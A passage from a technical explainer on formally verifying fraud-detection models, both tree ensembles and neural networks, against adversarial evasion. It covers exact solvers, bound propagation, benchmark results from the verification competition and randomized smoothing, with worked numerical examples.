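| 2 | Amount above $800 | +0.6 | −0.5 |
| 3 | Account age 30 days or less | −0.3 | +1.4 |
| 4 | Device new to the account | +0.4 | −1.0 |

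A fraudster makes a $900 payment from a 10-day-old account on a new device, and the model gives it a score of 1.7. Under the budget, the account age can range from 10 to 70 days and the amount from $700 to $1,100, but the device stays fixed.

The simplest verifier adds up the lowest output each tree can give within these limits: −0.8 − 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.4 = −1.2. No allowed payment can score less than this sum, so a positive sum would have been a certificate. A negative sum doesn't show whether any allowed payment scores below zero, so the verifier returns "undecided".

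The sum is too pessimistic because it combines values from trees 1 and 3 that cannot occur together. Tree 1 gives −0.8 only if the account is over 30 days old, and tree 3 gives −0.3 only if it is not. In their work on *CERBO*, a method for training loan models whose refusals applicants can reverse, Hossain, Fuad and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in this kind of bound: a single change can rarely reach the worst leaves of different trees at once.

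A more careful verifier considers only compatible leaves, those whose boxes share at least one allowed payment. There are four combinations.

| Account age | Amount | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Tree 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days or less | above $800 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −0.3 | +0.4 | 1.7 |
| 30 days or less | $800 or less | +1.0 | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.4 | 0.6 |
| over 30 days | above $800 | −0.8 | +0.6 | +1.4 | +0.4 | 1.6 |
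| over 30 days | $800 or less | −0.8 | −0.5 | +1.4 | +0.4 | 0.5 |

The lowest total is 0.5, so the system flags every payment in the perturbation set, and the verifier can certify the original one.

Suppose the fraudster has taken over a customer's phone, which the bank already recognizes. Tree 4 then gives −1.0 instead of +0.4. At $900 the payment scores 0.3 and the system still flags it, but at $800 or less it scores −0.8 and passes. The certificate remains true because it covered only payments from a new device. The operator wrongly assumed that the fraudster could not change the device.

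### Why hundreds of trees are hard

Each tree in the example uses only one feature, so a verifier could find the worst account age and the worst amount separately. Real trees combine several features, and choosing a leaf in one tree restricts which leaves can be chosen in many others.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) proved in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that deciding whether any input gives an ensemble a positive total is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with the instance's size. By symmetry, it is also NP-complete to decide whether any input gives a negative total, which is what a fraudster wants.

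Kantchelian and colleagues start their proof from 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and solving it means finding true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. They turn each clause into a small tree. If there are 13 clauses, the one path on which the clause is false ends in a leaf worth −13, and every other leaf is worth +1. An input that satisfies all the clauses has a total of 13. If even one clause is false, the total is at most −13 + 12 = −1. A fast method that could find an input with a positive total in any ensemble that has one would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

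This is a worst-case result, and ensembles trained on real data may be much easier to verify. Restricting the attacker to a few features also makes verification easier. Chen and colleagues show that exactly verifying an ensemble of K trees with n leaves each and d features takes time of order n^K or (2Kn)^d, whichever is smaller. The second expression is polynomial when d is fixed.

For example, 200 trees with eight leaves each contain 1,400 conditions. If the attacker can change only three numerical features, the thresholds on those features divide the perturbation set into at most about 100 million cells. The score is constant within each cell, so a computer can check them all, whereas it could not check all 8^200 ways to pick one leaf from each tree. Each feature that an operator can justifiably freeze therefore makes verification easier.

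### Exact answers from general-purpose solvers

Kantchelian and colleagues also showed how to get exact answers with a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers exist for such programs. The translation has five parts:

- Each condition, such as "amount above $800", becomes a variable that equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false. Trees that use the same condition share the variable.
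- Inequalities keep conditions on one feature consistent. An amount above $800 is also above $500.
- Each leaf gets a variable. In every tree exactly one leaf variable equals 1, and it must agree with the conditions on the path to that leaf.
- One inequality requires the total to fall on the other side of the decision threshold.
- The solver minimises the distance from the original record.

In the four-tree example, let a, m and d equal 1 when the account is at most 30 days old, the amount is above $800 and the device is new. The total simplifies to

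0.1a + 1.1m + 1.4d − 0.9.

The device is fixed as new, so d = 1, and the total is lowest, at 0.5, when a and m are both 0. No solution has a total of zero or less, so the payment is certified. Trees 1 and 3 share the variable a, which rules out the impossible combination that gave −1.2.

For a payment that can evade the model, the solver returns r* and the nearest record that evades it. The solver can measure distance by L1, L2, L∞ or the number of changed features, with a separate weight for each feature if it counts changes. If changing each feature has a flat price, the operator can use the prices as weights, and the solver will find the cheapest evasion in dollars.

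*Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) presents VeriGB, a tool that uses a different kind of solver, called an SMT solver. An SMT solver takes a formula that mixes logic with arithmetic and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. VeriGB's formula describes each leaf by its output and the conditions on its path, requires every tree to end in one of its leaves, and adds up the outputs of those leaves. It also requires that the altered record lie within the budget and that the decision change. Values that satisfy the formula are a counterexample, and a proof that none exist is a certificate. To save time, VeriGB first removes leaves that the attacker cannot reach, such as the known-device leaf in the example.

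*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026), a study of models that predict ground movement in earthquakes, notes that the solver always finishes eventually on formulas of this kind. This can take a long time, so Einziger and colleagues stopped each check after 10 minutes. They tested 200 images of handwritten digits, letting every pixel change by one step on a scale from 0 to 255. The table gives the share of images for which VeriGB timed out.

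| Tree depth | 20 trees | 50 trees | 100 trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 0% | 6% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 0% | 8.5% | 60% |

With 100 trees of depth 10, VeriGB certified 15% of the images and found counterexamples for 25%, so the true share of robust images could be anywhere from 15% to 75%.

On models that predict house prices, VeriGB ran out of time for only 16% of houses, even with 500 trees. Only six features could change in that task, compared with 784 pixels in the digit images. This probably explains much of the difference, though the tasks also differ in other ways. An operator should therefore be wary of a tool's advertised number of trees if it comes without the tree depth and the number of features that can change.

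### Cliques and faster bounds

Chen and colleagues turn the search for compatible leaves into a graph problem. They draw a point for every leaf the attacker can reach, and connect two points if their leaves belong to different trees and have overlapping boxes. In the four-tree example, a line connects the leaf worth −0.8 in tree 1 to the leaf worth +1.4 in tree 3, but not to the leaf worth −0.3.

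A clique is a set of points in a graph that are all connected to one another. Because the leaves are boxes, any clique containing one leaf from every tree has an input that reaches all of those leaves. If every pair in a group of intervals overlaps, all the intervals share a value. A box is an interval in each feature, so boxes that overlap in pairs also share a common point. This is not true of circles, since three circles can overlap in pairs without all sharing a point. Finding the worst payment therefore means finding the clique with the lowest total. The four rows of the earlier table are the four cliques.

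Listing every clique is still too slow for a large ensemble, so Chen and colleagues merge trees in small groups. Within each group, their program finds all compatible combinations of leaves and treats each combination as a new leaf, with its own box and output. It then adds up the lowest output of each group. The resulting bound is never worse than the one from adding up single trees. It is exact if the program keeps merging until one group remains, and still valid if the program stops earlier.

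How much a merge helps depends on which trees it combines. In the example, merging trees 1 and 2 gives a lowest output of −1.3 and merging trees 3 and 4 gives 0.1, so the sum is still −1.2. Merging tree 1 with tree 3 gives 0.6 and merging tree 2 with tree 4 gives −0.1, so the sum is 0.5, which is the exact answer.

In 2019 the method was much faster than earlier exact verification. On a digit-recognition model with 200 trees, it took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about 10 minutes for the mixed-integer program. On HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset, it took 1.29 seconds instead of 68 minutes. The average radius it certified was 79% of the exact one on HIGGS and 66% on a dataset of spam web pages.

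Chen and colleagues also tried to speed up the mixed-integer program by letting its whole-number variables take fractional values. On HIGGS this still took 50 minutes, and the certified radius was an eighth of the exact one.

The clique method accepts any box as the perturbation set. Each feature can have its own limit, and some features can stay fixed, so the method suits limits that an operator has worked out from prices.

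Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, criticised the merging method because nothing guides it towards the merges that matter and each round takes much longer than the one before. It also produces an actual counterexample only if it runs to the end. Their program, Veritas, chooses leaves one tree at a time. For each partial choice, it adds the outputs of the chosen leaves to the best output the attacker could still get from each remaining tree, given those choices. It always continues with the partial choice that has the best total.

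In the four-tree example, Veritas would need only one step. If tree 1 gives −0.8, the account is over 30 days old and tree 3 must give +1.4, so the total cannot be lower than −0.8 − 0.5 + 1.4 + 0.4 = 0.5. If tree 1 gives +1.0, the total cannot be lower than 0.6. The total stays above zero in both cases, so the payment is certified. On larger models, an operator can interrupt Veritas at any time and get lower and upper bounds on the lowest total. Devos and colleagues report that Veritas was orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods and gave tighter bounds when time ran out.

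Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani extended another tool, VoTE, to start from a coarse approximation and refine it where it is inconclusive. In the example, it would be enough to split the range of account ages at 30 days and add up the trees' lowest outputs separately for each part.

### Model sizes in 2025 and 2026

The most useful recent timings come from research on loans. Hossain and colleagues study recourse, meaning a change within an applicant's reach that would turn a refusal into an approval. To check whether a refused applicant has recourse, a program must search for a change within a set limit that flips the decision. A verifier runs the same search to check whether a fraudster could flip a decision.

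Their models had 100 trees of depth 8. Solving the mixed-integer program took 0.9 to 4.1 seconds per person and hit the 20-second limit only once across 384 models and 35,009 people. At four seconds each, an operator could check 4,000 flagged frauds in about four and a half hours on one machine, well within the time available before a launch. Frauds that the model misses need no check, since they cannot count towards certified recall.

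The budget in these tests limited the total change across all features. Hossain and colleagues prove that when two or more features can change, no set of separate limits on each feature can exactly match such a budget. A mixed-integer program avoids this problem because it can include the total budget as one more inequality.

Hossain and colleagues counted the person whose check reached the time limit as having no recourse, which is cautious when promising recourse to applicants. A fraud verifier that did the same would issue a certificate without a proof, so it must count a timeout as undecided. Hossain and colleagues also have a much faster program that takes milliseconds, but it proves that a change within the allowed limit exists, so a fraud team could use it as an attack.

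The four datasets in this exact test had only 13 to 23 columns, far fewer than the 537 in the encoded version of IEEE-CIS. Larger models may also take much longer to verify, since *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) found that verification time grew exponentially with model size. Its reported times ranged from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, depending largely on the dataset. Random forests took about ten times as long as boosted trees, an advantage for fraud teams that use XGBoost or LightGBM.

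Some recent tools handle much larger ensembles, but they test a different property, sensitivity, which is whether changing certain features can flip the decision for any possible input. The lateral-spreading study cites one that combines mixed-integer and SMT solvers and scales to 800 trees, though that size limit may not apply to checks on individual payments. *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) also tests sensitivity.

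### Training a model that is easy to verify

An operator who can still retrain the model can also use a large-spread ensemble, introduced in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023). Its thresholds are far enough apart that verification takes little computation. If the attacker can move a feature by up to k, any two thresholds on that feature in different trees must be more than 2k apart. A change of at most k in either direction can then cross thresholds in only one tree.

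When different trees' thresholds on the same feature are far enough apart, the attacker can reach the worst leaf of every tree at the same time. Adding up the lowest outputs, which was too pessimistic in the four-tree example, then gives the exact answer under an L∞ budget. The example violates this condition because trees 1 and 3 both have a threshold at 30 days. If tree 3's threshold were at 200 days instead, the two would be far enough apart for a 60-day budget on account age. The sum would still be −1.2, but a fraudster could reach it with a 40-day-old account and an amount of $750, so it would be a real counterexample.

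The 2023 method pruned existing ensembles in which each tree casts one vote. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to boosted trees by modifying LightGBM. Once a tree uses a threshold, later trees cannot use any threshold on the same feature that is too close to it. If no permitted thresholds remain, the training program has to stop adding trees.

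Verification then takes linear time for L∞ budgets. It remains NP-hard for budgets that add up changes across features, because the attacker has to choose which trees to spend the budget on. Suppose an attacker with $4 can lower one tree's output by 1.1 for $3, or two other trees' outputs by 0.9 and 0.8 for $2 each. The attacker does best by skipping the tree with the largest single reduction and lowering the other two, for a total of 1.7.

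Calzavara and colleagues solve this as a knapsack problem, the classic puzzle of packing the most valuable items within a weight limit. Let M(i, q) be the largest drop in the score that the attacker can get from the first i trees by spending at most q. Then M(0, q) = 0, and for each further tree

M(i, q) = max { M(i−1, q), M(i−1, q − cost) + drop },

where the maximum also runs over all the affordable leaves of tree i, each with its own cost and drop. The payment is certified if its score minus the final M is still positive. The method needs costs in whole units. Rounding costs down and the budget up keeps it sound, at the price of some false alarms.

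The time savings can be large. Calzavara and colleagues' verifier took 4 seconds on 500 web pages from the spam dataset at the largest L∞ budget tested. SILVA, an exact verifier for ordinary ensembles, took 2,142 seconds on an ordinary model of the same size. SILVA was sometimes faster on digit images, taking 1 second against 13 at the smallest budget, and the researchers have no clear explanation.

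The loss in accuracy depends on the budget and the type of ensemble. On spam pages, the older voting ensembles fell to 0.85 accuracy at the largest budget in the comparison, while large-spread boosted trees reached 0.97. With L∞ budgets, boosted trees lost no accuracy, to two decimal places, on any of the three datasets. With budgets that limit the number of changed features or the sum of the changes, they lost at most 0.03, falling from 0.99 to 0.96 on spam pages.

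These L∞ budgets were very small, though, at most 0.0008 on the spam pages. If a feature runs from 0 to 1, up to 625 trees can use it at that budget, but only five can at a budget of 0.1. Only one tree can use a feature if the attacker can give it any value, or if the budget limits how many features can change. The spam dataset has 254 features, so its trees had plenty of others available. A fraud model that relies heavily on account age, which fraudsters can change by months, could lose more.

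Features that the attacker cannot change don't need the restriction, since no alteration can cross their thresholds. Exempting them could matter a great deal for yes-or-no columns, because each has only one useful threshold and the restriction would otherwise confine it to a single tree.

The closest evidence to fraud comes from two Twitter spam datasets, which Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues added in the published version of the paper. The researchers tested limits on how much the score can change, including when every cheaply altered feature can take any value. The F1 score was at most 0.03 lower than with ordinary boosted trees, and checking all 63,401 test links took at most 12 seconds. On the links, the large-spread model at first recognised spam poorly, so the researchers had to give spam examples more weight in training. Roughly half the examples in each dataset are spam. Where fraud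 makes up 0.17% of payments, as in CCFD, the loss of recall could be larger, and an operator would have to measure it before choosing a large-spread model.

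## Certifying neural networks around a given input

Some operators screen payments with a neural network instead of a tree ensemble, and the methods for trees do not work on it. A tree ensemble's score is constant within each of a finite number of boxes, but a neural network's score can change with every cent of the amount. It has no leaves to search, so most verifiers calculate bounds on its score.

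A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum z through an activation function. The most common activation function is ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Its graph bends once, at zero. Without these bends, the network would be a single weighted sum, and its lowest value over a range of inputs would be easy to calculate.

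The following network has two neurons and computes a fraud score y from one feature:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) + 0.5.

The input x is the payment amount, in standard deviations above the average, and the system flags the payment when the score y is positive. The fraudster can choose any x from 0 to 2. The score rises from 0.5 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 1 and then stays at 1.5, so the system flags the payment whatever amount the fraudster chooses. A verifier has to prove this without trying every amount.

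### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation carries a range of values through the network, one layer at a time. The lowest possible value of a weighted sum combines the lower limits of the inputs with positive weights and the upper limits of the inputs with negative weights. ReLU never falls as its input rises, so the verifier simply applies it to both limits. In the example:

1. x lies between 0 and 2, so ReLU(x) also lies between 0 and 2.
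2. x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1.
3. The score is therefore at least 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5.

The verifier returns "undecided", although no payment can score −0.5. ReLU(x) is 0 only at x = 0, and ReLU(x − 1) is 1 only at x = 2, so the bound combines values that cannot occur together. Adding the lowest outputs of separate trees had the same flaw. In a network with many layers, ranges that are too wide in one layer widen the ranges in the next. But the method is very fast because it takes little more work than running the network twice.

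### Straight lines in place of bends

Linear relaxation gives tighter limits because it keeps track of how each neuron depends on x. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, one that never goes below the function and one that never goes above it. If z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the upper line joins the two ends of the graph:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

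For the second neuron, z is x − 1, l is −1 and u is 1, so ReLU(x − 1) ≤ x/2. The first neuron needs no approximation, because its input is never negative and ReLU(x) equals x. The score subtracts the second neuron's output, so an upper limit on that output gives a lower limit on the score:

y ≥ x − x/2 + 0.5 = x/2 + 0.5 ≥ 0.5.

This certifies the payment, and 0.5 is also the true minimum. CROWN, the best-known family of such methods, applies the same idea to networks with many layers. It works backwards from the output, replacing neurons with lines until the limit on the score is a weighted sum of the original features. It then finds the lowest value of that sum over the perturbation set.

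The lower line leaves the verifier a choice, because any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 stays at or below ReLU(z). Suppose the fraudster can also choose amounts down to one standard deviation below the average, so that x runs from −1 to 2. Now the first neuron bends within the range too, and the upper line for the second neuron becomes (x + 1)/3. The limit is

y ≥ αx − (x + 1)/3 + 0.5.

A slope of 0 or 1 gives a lower limit of −0.5 on y, which is inconclusive. With a slope of 1/3, the terms in x cancel and leave y ≥ 1/6, which is a certificate. α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, adjusting them step by step in the direction that raises the limit.

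### Splitting the undecided cases

The limit of 1/6 is still below the true minimum of 0.5. If the system flagged only payments that score above 0.3, the verifier would again be undecided. Branch-and-bound then divides the problem into parts and calculates a separate limit for each one. In the original example, where x runs from 0 to 2, a single split at x = 1 is enough even for interval bounds:

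- If x is between 0 and 1, the first neuron gives at least 0 and the second gives exactly 0, so the score is at least 0.5.
- If x is between 1 and 2, the first neuron gives at least 1 and the second at most 1, so the score is again at least 0.5.

The verifier keeps splitting any part it cannot decide. It can split the range of a feature, as here, or split a neuron by assuming that the neuron's input z is negative in one branch and positive in the other. The neuron then has no bend in either branch. An extension called β-CROWN builds these assumptions into the linear limits. Once the verifier has split every neuron that can bend, the network is a plain weighted sum in each branch, and a solver can settle the question exactly. The method is therefore complete for ReLU networks, given enough time.

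That time can be very long, because each additional neuron can double the number of branches, so 40 neurons could produce about a trillion. Some instances are bound to be hard, because a 3-SAT formula can be turned into a network with one hidden layer, much as Kantchelian and colleagues turned such formulas into trees. In practice, good linear limits let the verifier settle most branches early, without splitting them further.

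### Results from the verification competition

Every year, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) runs verifiers on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. Each problem specifies a network, a range for every input, a property of the output and a time limit. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 13 tools and 3,373 problems from 24 benchmarks in the main track.

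The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation and branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It proved the property in 1,982 problems and found a counterexample in 1,182, solving 94% of the total. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same tool solved 2,575 of 2,699 problems, or 95%. The lower count does not mean that the tool got worse, because the main track had only 16 benchmarks that year.

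The table shows the share of problems that α,β-CROWN solved on eight benchmarks. Parameters are the network's weights and constants. A time limit marked "about" is an average over the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | 30 | 4,000 | 20 s | 100% | 100% |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 5 | 13,000 | 116 s | 100% | 100% |
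| Collins RUL (wear of aircraft parts) | 400–800 | 60,000–262,000 | about 350 s | 100% | 100% |
| MalBeWare (malware) | about 4,000 | 102,000–1.5 million | about 100 s | 100% | 100% |
| ViT (images) | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 100 s | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| VGGNet16 (images) | 150,528 | 138 million | about 1,200 s | 100% | 100% |

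The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to certify. The tool solved all 18 problems for VGGNet16, the largest network, but fewer than two thirds of the problems for the much smaller ViT networks. Some of the VGGNet16 problems let only one pixel change. ViT networks are transformers, whose operations are harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLU.

The percentages also depend on which problems were selected. For ViT and CIFAR-100, the α,β-CROWN team removed the images that a basic version of CROWN could certify, so the percentages describe the harder cases. An operator who checked every flagged fraud, including the easy cases, might see a higher percentage. The two years are only roughly comparable because some benchmarks draw new problems each time.

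None of the benchmarks, including six in a second track, uses a table of transactions. safeNLP has the closest format, with 30 numerical inputs, a separate range for each, and two classes. But its inputs are numerical summaries of sentences, and none is a category such as card type. Collins RUL includes problems in which between 2 and 16 inputs can change by 5% to 40% while the rest stay fixed, which is similar to a fraud problem where a mask limits which inputs can change.

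A fraud network for the 537 encoded columns of IEEE-CIS, with hidden layers of 256 and 128 neurons, would have about 171,000 parameters. This is within the range of the Collins RUL networks, so size alone should not prevent verification. The size of the change an attacker can make may matter more, and an operator would have to test its effect on the actual model.

If a verifier lets each of the four columns that encode card type range from 0 to 1, the perturbation set includes impossible records that are half one card and half another, so a counterexample might be one of these impossible records. The competition's file format allows a set made up of several boxes, so the operator can define one box for each card type and let only the numerical features vary within it. The 480 combinations of card type, email domain and device considered earlier would need 480 boxes, each easier to check than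 the single large one.

An operator without verification specialists might start with a tool like SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry by Konstantin Kaulen. It first runs an attack that follows the slope of the network's output, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits a problem into smaller ones. It solved 46% of the main track and 99% of the malware problems. Vibecheck, which two researchers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, solved 3,108 problems and came second. Capable verifiers have evidently become much easier to build, though any verifier can contain bugs.

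### Training a network to be certifiable

Training can make a network easier to certify. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the model is on the training records. Certified training calculates the loss from the worst score that the bounds allow anywhere in the perturbation set, so the network learns weights that keep those bounds on the correct side of the threshold.

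Training on interval bounds alone tends to cost a lot of accuracy, because the bounds are so pessimistic. A method called MTL-IBP mixes two losses:

loss = (1 − w) × loss on an attacked record + w × loss from the interval bounds.

A larger w makes the network easier to certify, usually at the expense of its accuracy on unaltered records.

One of the 2026 benchmarks uses six networks trained in this way, which Ladner and colleagues describe as state of the art. Before the competition, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per check. Certified accuracy is the verified accuracy described earlier, with timeouts counted as failures.

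| Images | Change allowed per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

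Networks trained only for accuracy classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the smaller budget lowers accuracy by over 10 percentage points and the larger one by nearly 40. The larger budget is about 3% of a pixel's range, similar to the limit that Ben-Tov and colleagues set for each ordered feature in a table.

Current verifiers time out on too many images to show which of the two networks is more robust. At the smaller budget, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the standard network's. But if every timed-out image were certifiable, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%.

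The loss of accuracy from certification could be quite different for a fraud model. An attacker can change every pixel of an image but only some fields of a payment, and the fixed fields keep all their information. But fraudsters can change features such as account age by far more than 3% of their range. Because fraud is rare, an operator would also have to give frauds extra weight in training and judge the result by certified recall.

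### Certifying a vote over noisy copies

Interval bounds and linear relaxation require access to the network's internals, and they take more time and memory as the network grows. Randomized smoothing avoids both problems by treating the model as a black box. Cullen and colleagues note that it works with almost any architecture, because it only makes changes before the model's input and after its output. Researchers have used it on tree-based models as well as neural networks, for example in *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026).

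The software makes many copies of a payment, adds random noise to each and runs the original model on all of them. It then returns the class that the model predicts most often. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), the noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve) with standard deviation σ, and it is much larger than the changes it protects against. The large random changes are meant to mask a small deliberate one.

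Let p be the probability that the original model flags a noisy copy. Write Φ(t) for the share of a bell curve that lies below t standard deviations above its average, and Φ⁻¹ for the reverse calculation. If a fraudster moves the payment by an L2 distance r, the probability of a flag cannot fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

This stays above one half, so that a majority of the votes still flag the payment, as long as r is less than

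σΦ⁻¹(p).

That is the certified radius for a model with two classes.

The exact value of p is unknown, so the software estimates it from a sample. Suppose the model flags all of 1,000 noisy copies. If p were below 0.993, the chance of this result would be less than about 1 in 1,000, so p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 2.46, or about 1.23. If payment amounts have a standard deviation of $250, this radius covers a change of up to about $308 in the payment amount when nothing else changes.

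A less decisive vote gives a much smaller radius. If the model flags 900 of the 1,000 copies, p is at least 0.867 at the same confidence, and the radius falls to 0.56. The radius grows slowly with the number of copies. When the vote is unanimous, it is 1.60 with 10,000 copies and 1.91 with 100,000.

Unlike certificates from bounds, each of these has a small chance of being wrong. At 99.9% confidence for each payment, an operator who certifies 4,000 frauds should allow for about four wrong certificates. To keep the chance of any wrong certificate below 0.1%, the operator could require higher confidence for each payment, which would reduce the radius in the unanimous example from 1.23 to 1.08.

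The certificate also applies only to the vote, so if the operator certifies the vote but deploys the original model, the live system has no certificate. Deploying the vote requires running the model many times for each payment, although the runs can happen in parallel. When the vote is close, the software can abstain and pass the payment to an analyst.

Noise also makes records harder to classify. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a payment amount has a standard deviation of about $125, so developers usually train the original model on noisy records. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) limits the problem by adding noise only to the features that the attacker controls. If the attacker controls four features, this approach would turn the L2 radius of 1.23 into a guaranteed L∞ radius of 0.62, or about $154 on the payment amount.

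The same paper compares the certificates with attacks on the smoothed model. On every dataset, more records survived the attacks than had certificates, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper attributes this gap to conservative statistics, since it used only 200 noisy copies to certify each record, but that is probably only part of the reason. The researchers developed the attacks against a separate XGBoost model, and attacks aimed directly at the smoothed model might have succeeded more often. The two percentages also have different denominators, because the attack results leave out records that the model already got wrong.

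### Noise for card types and other categories

Gaussian noise suits amounts and dates but not categories. If a payment uses the second of four card types, its card-type columns are 0, 1, 0, 0. Adding noise might change them to 0.3, 0.8, −0.4, 0.1, which doesn't correspond to any card type.

The certificate is also hard to use. Switching the card type changes two columns by 1 each, an L2 distance of √2, or about 1.41. The radius of 1.23 from 1,000 unanimous votes is too small to cover this change. Covering it would require σ of at least 0.58, and covering a change of card type, email domain and device together would require σ of about 1, as large as the gap between a 0 and a 1. Noise that large would hide much of the information the model needs about an honest customer's card.

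A better kind of noise replaces categories with other real categories. Suppose the software keeps the card type with probability 0.4 and otherwise picks one of the four types at random. For two payments that differ only in card type, the 60% of copies with randomly picked types are distributed identically. Changing the card type can therefore lower the share of flagged copies by at most 0.4. If that share was at least 0.993, it is still at least 0.593 after the change, so the system still flags the payment.

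The drawback is that only 55% of the copies show the true card type. Certifying against changes to two categories is even harder. At the same setting, both fields are random picks in only 36% of copies, so changing both could lower the share by 0.64, which is too much for the certificate to hold. The operator could restore it by keeping each category with probability 0.25, but this would hide even more information.

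Related methods exist for other discrete data. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes one that replaces random bytes of a program file. *RS-Del* (2023) instead deletes random elements of a sequence, and its certificates cover changes up to a certain edit distance, which is the number of elements an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. RS-Del might suit a fraud model that reads the sequence of recent payments on a card.

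Fraud records mix numbers and categories, so the most relevant methods certify both together. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) limits both the size of the change to the numerical features, measured in L2 distance, and the number of categories that can change. Its tabular test used a simple linear model on Adult, a census dataset. The method certified over 30% of records up to a radius of 1.9 when no category could change, but none beyond 0.75 when two could. The paper calls this experiment a sanity check, so it is weak evidence about fraud models, but the drop is what we would expect from the card-type calculation.

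Certifying an ensemble of decision stumps, which are trees with a single comparison, doesn't require sampling. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (2022) calculates exactly how the noise affects the ensemble's output. The resulting certificates cover numerical and categorical features together and hold with certainty. Most fraud models have deeper trees, though, so an operator would have to train a different model to use this method.

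### Different amounts of noise for different features

Noise with the same standard deviation may be far too large for one feature and too small for another. *MARS* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for network intrusion detectors, which classify internet traffic as harmless or malicious. Like payments, traffic records combine very different features, such as packet lengths, times and protocols.

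The system fits the shape and scale of the noise to the model, then reports a radius for each feature and an overall one. It also uses the slope of the smoothed model's output to enlarge the certified region. It can use Gaussian noise for L2 certificates, uniform noise for L∞ certificates, or Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than Gaussian noise, for L1 certificates. The L1 option could be useful against fraud. If an operator rescales each numerical feature so that changing it by one unit costs the attacker $1, the L1 distance is the total cost of the changes, and the certified radius is a dollar amount.

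Huang and colleagues tested two neural network detectors on data from a 2018 collection of network traffic, using 10,000 noisy copies for each certificate. They report a larger average radius than the best earlier method for traffic data, but most of the gains were small. Of the nine comparisons they list, the gain was below 0.25% in five, from 0.25% to 7.5% in three, and 94% in one, which involved a type of password-guessing attack. Smoothing methods designed for images did much worse, and one of them failed to certify many classes of traffic.

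They also attacked one detector directly, using malicious traffic from a network of hijacked computers. Smoothing raised the share of attacked records that the detector classified correctly by 34% under an L∞ attack, 14% under L2 and 10% under L1. Its accuracy on unaltered records of this kind stayed at 100%.

The separate radii showed that this detector was most sensitive to the time between packets and more robust to changes in packet length. A fraud team could use similar radii to decide which fields to protect or remove. But MARS converts protocols and other non-numerical fields into numbers before adding noise, so a radius for card type would have no clear meaning. An operator would still need noise that replaces one valid category with another.

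## Guarantees that cover every possible input

An operator who certifies 4,000 frauds from last quarter has 4,000 local proofs. These cover a payment that arrives tomorrow only if it falls inside one of the certified perturbation sets. For all other payments, the share of frauds certified is a forecast, which is reliable only if tomorrow's frauds resemble last quarter's.

Guarantees checked only on a test set may not hold for the records a model receives after deployment. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) points out that data often shift in security work, and that attackers can deliberately choose records unlike those in the test set. A global guarantee avoids this problem because it also covers records that no one has submitted yet.

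### Why no useful model is robust everywhere

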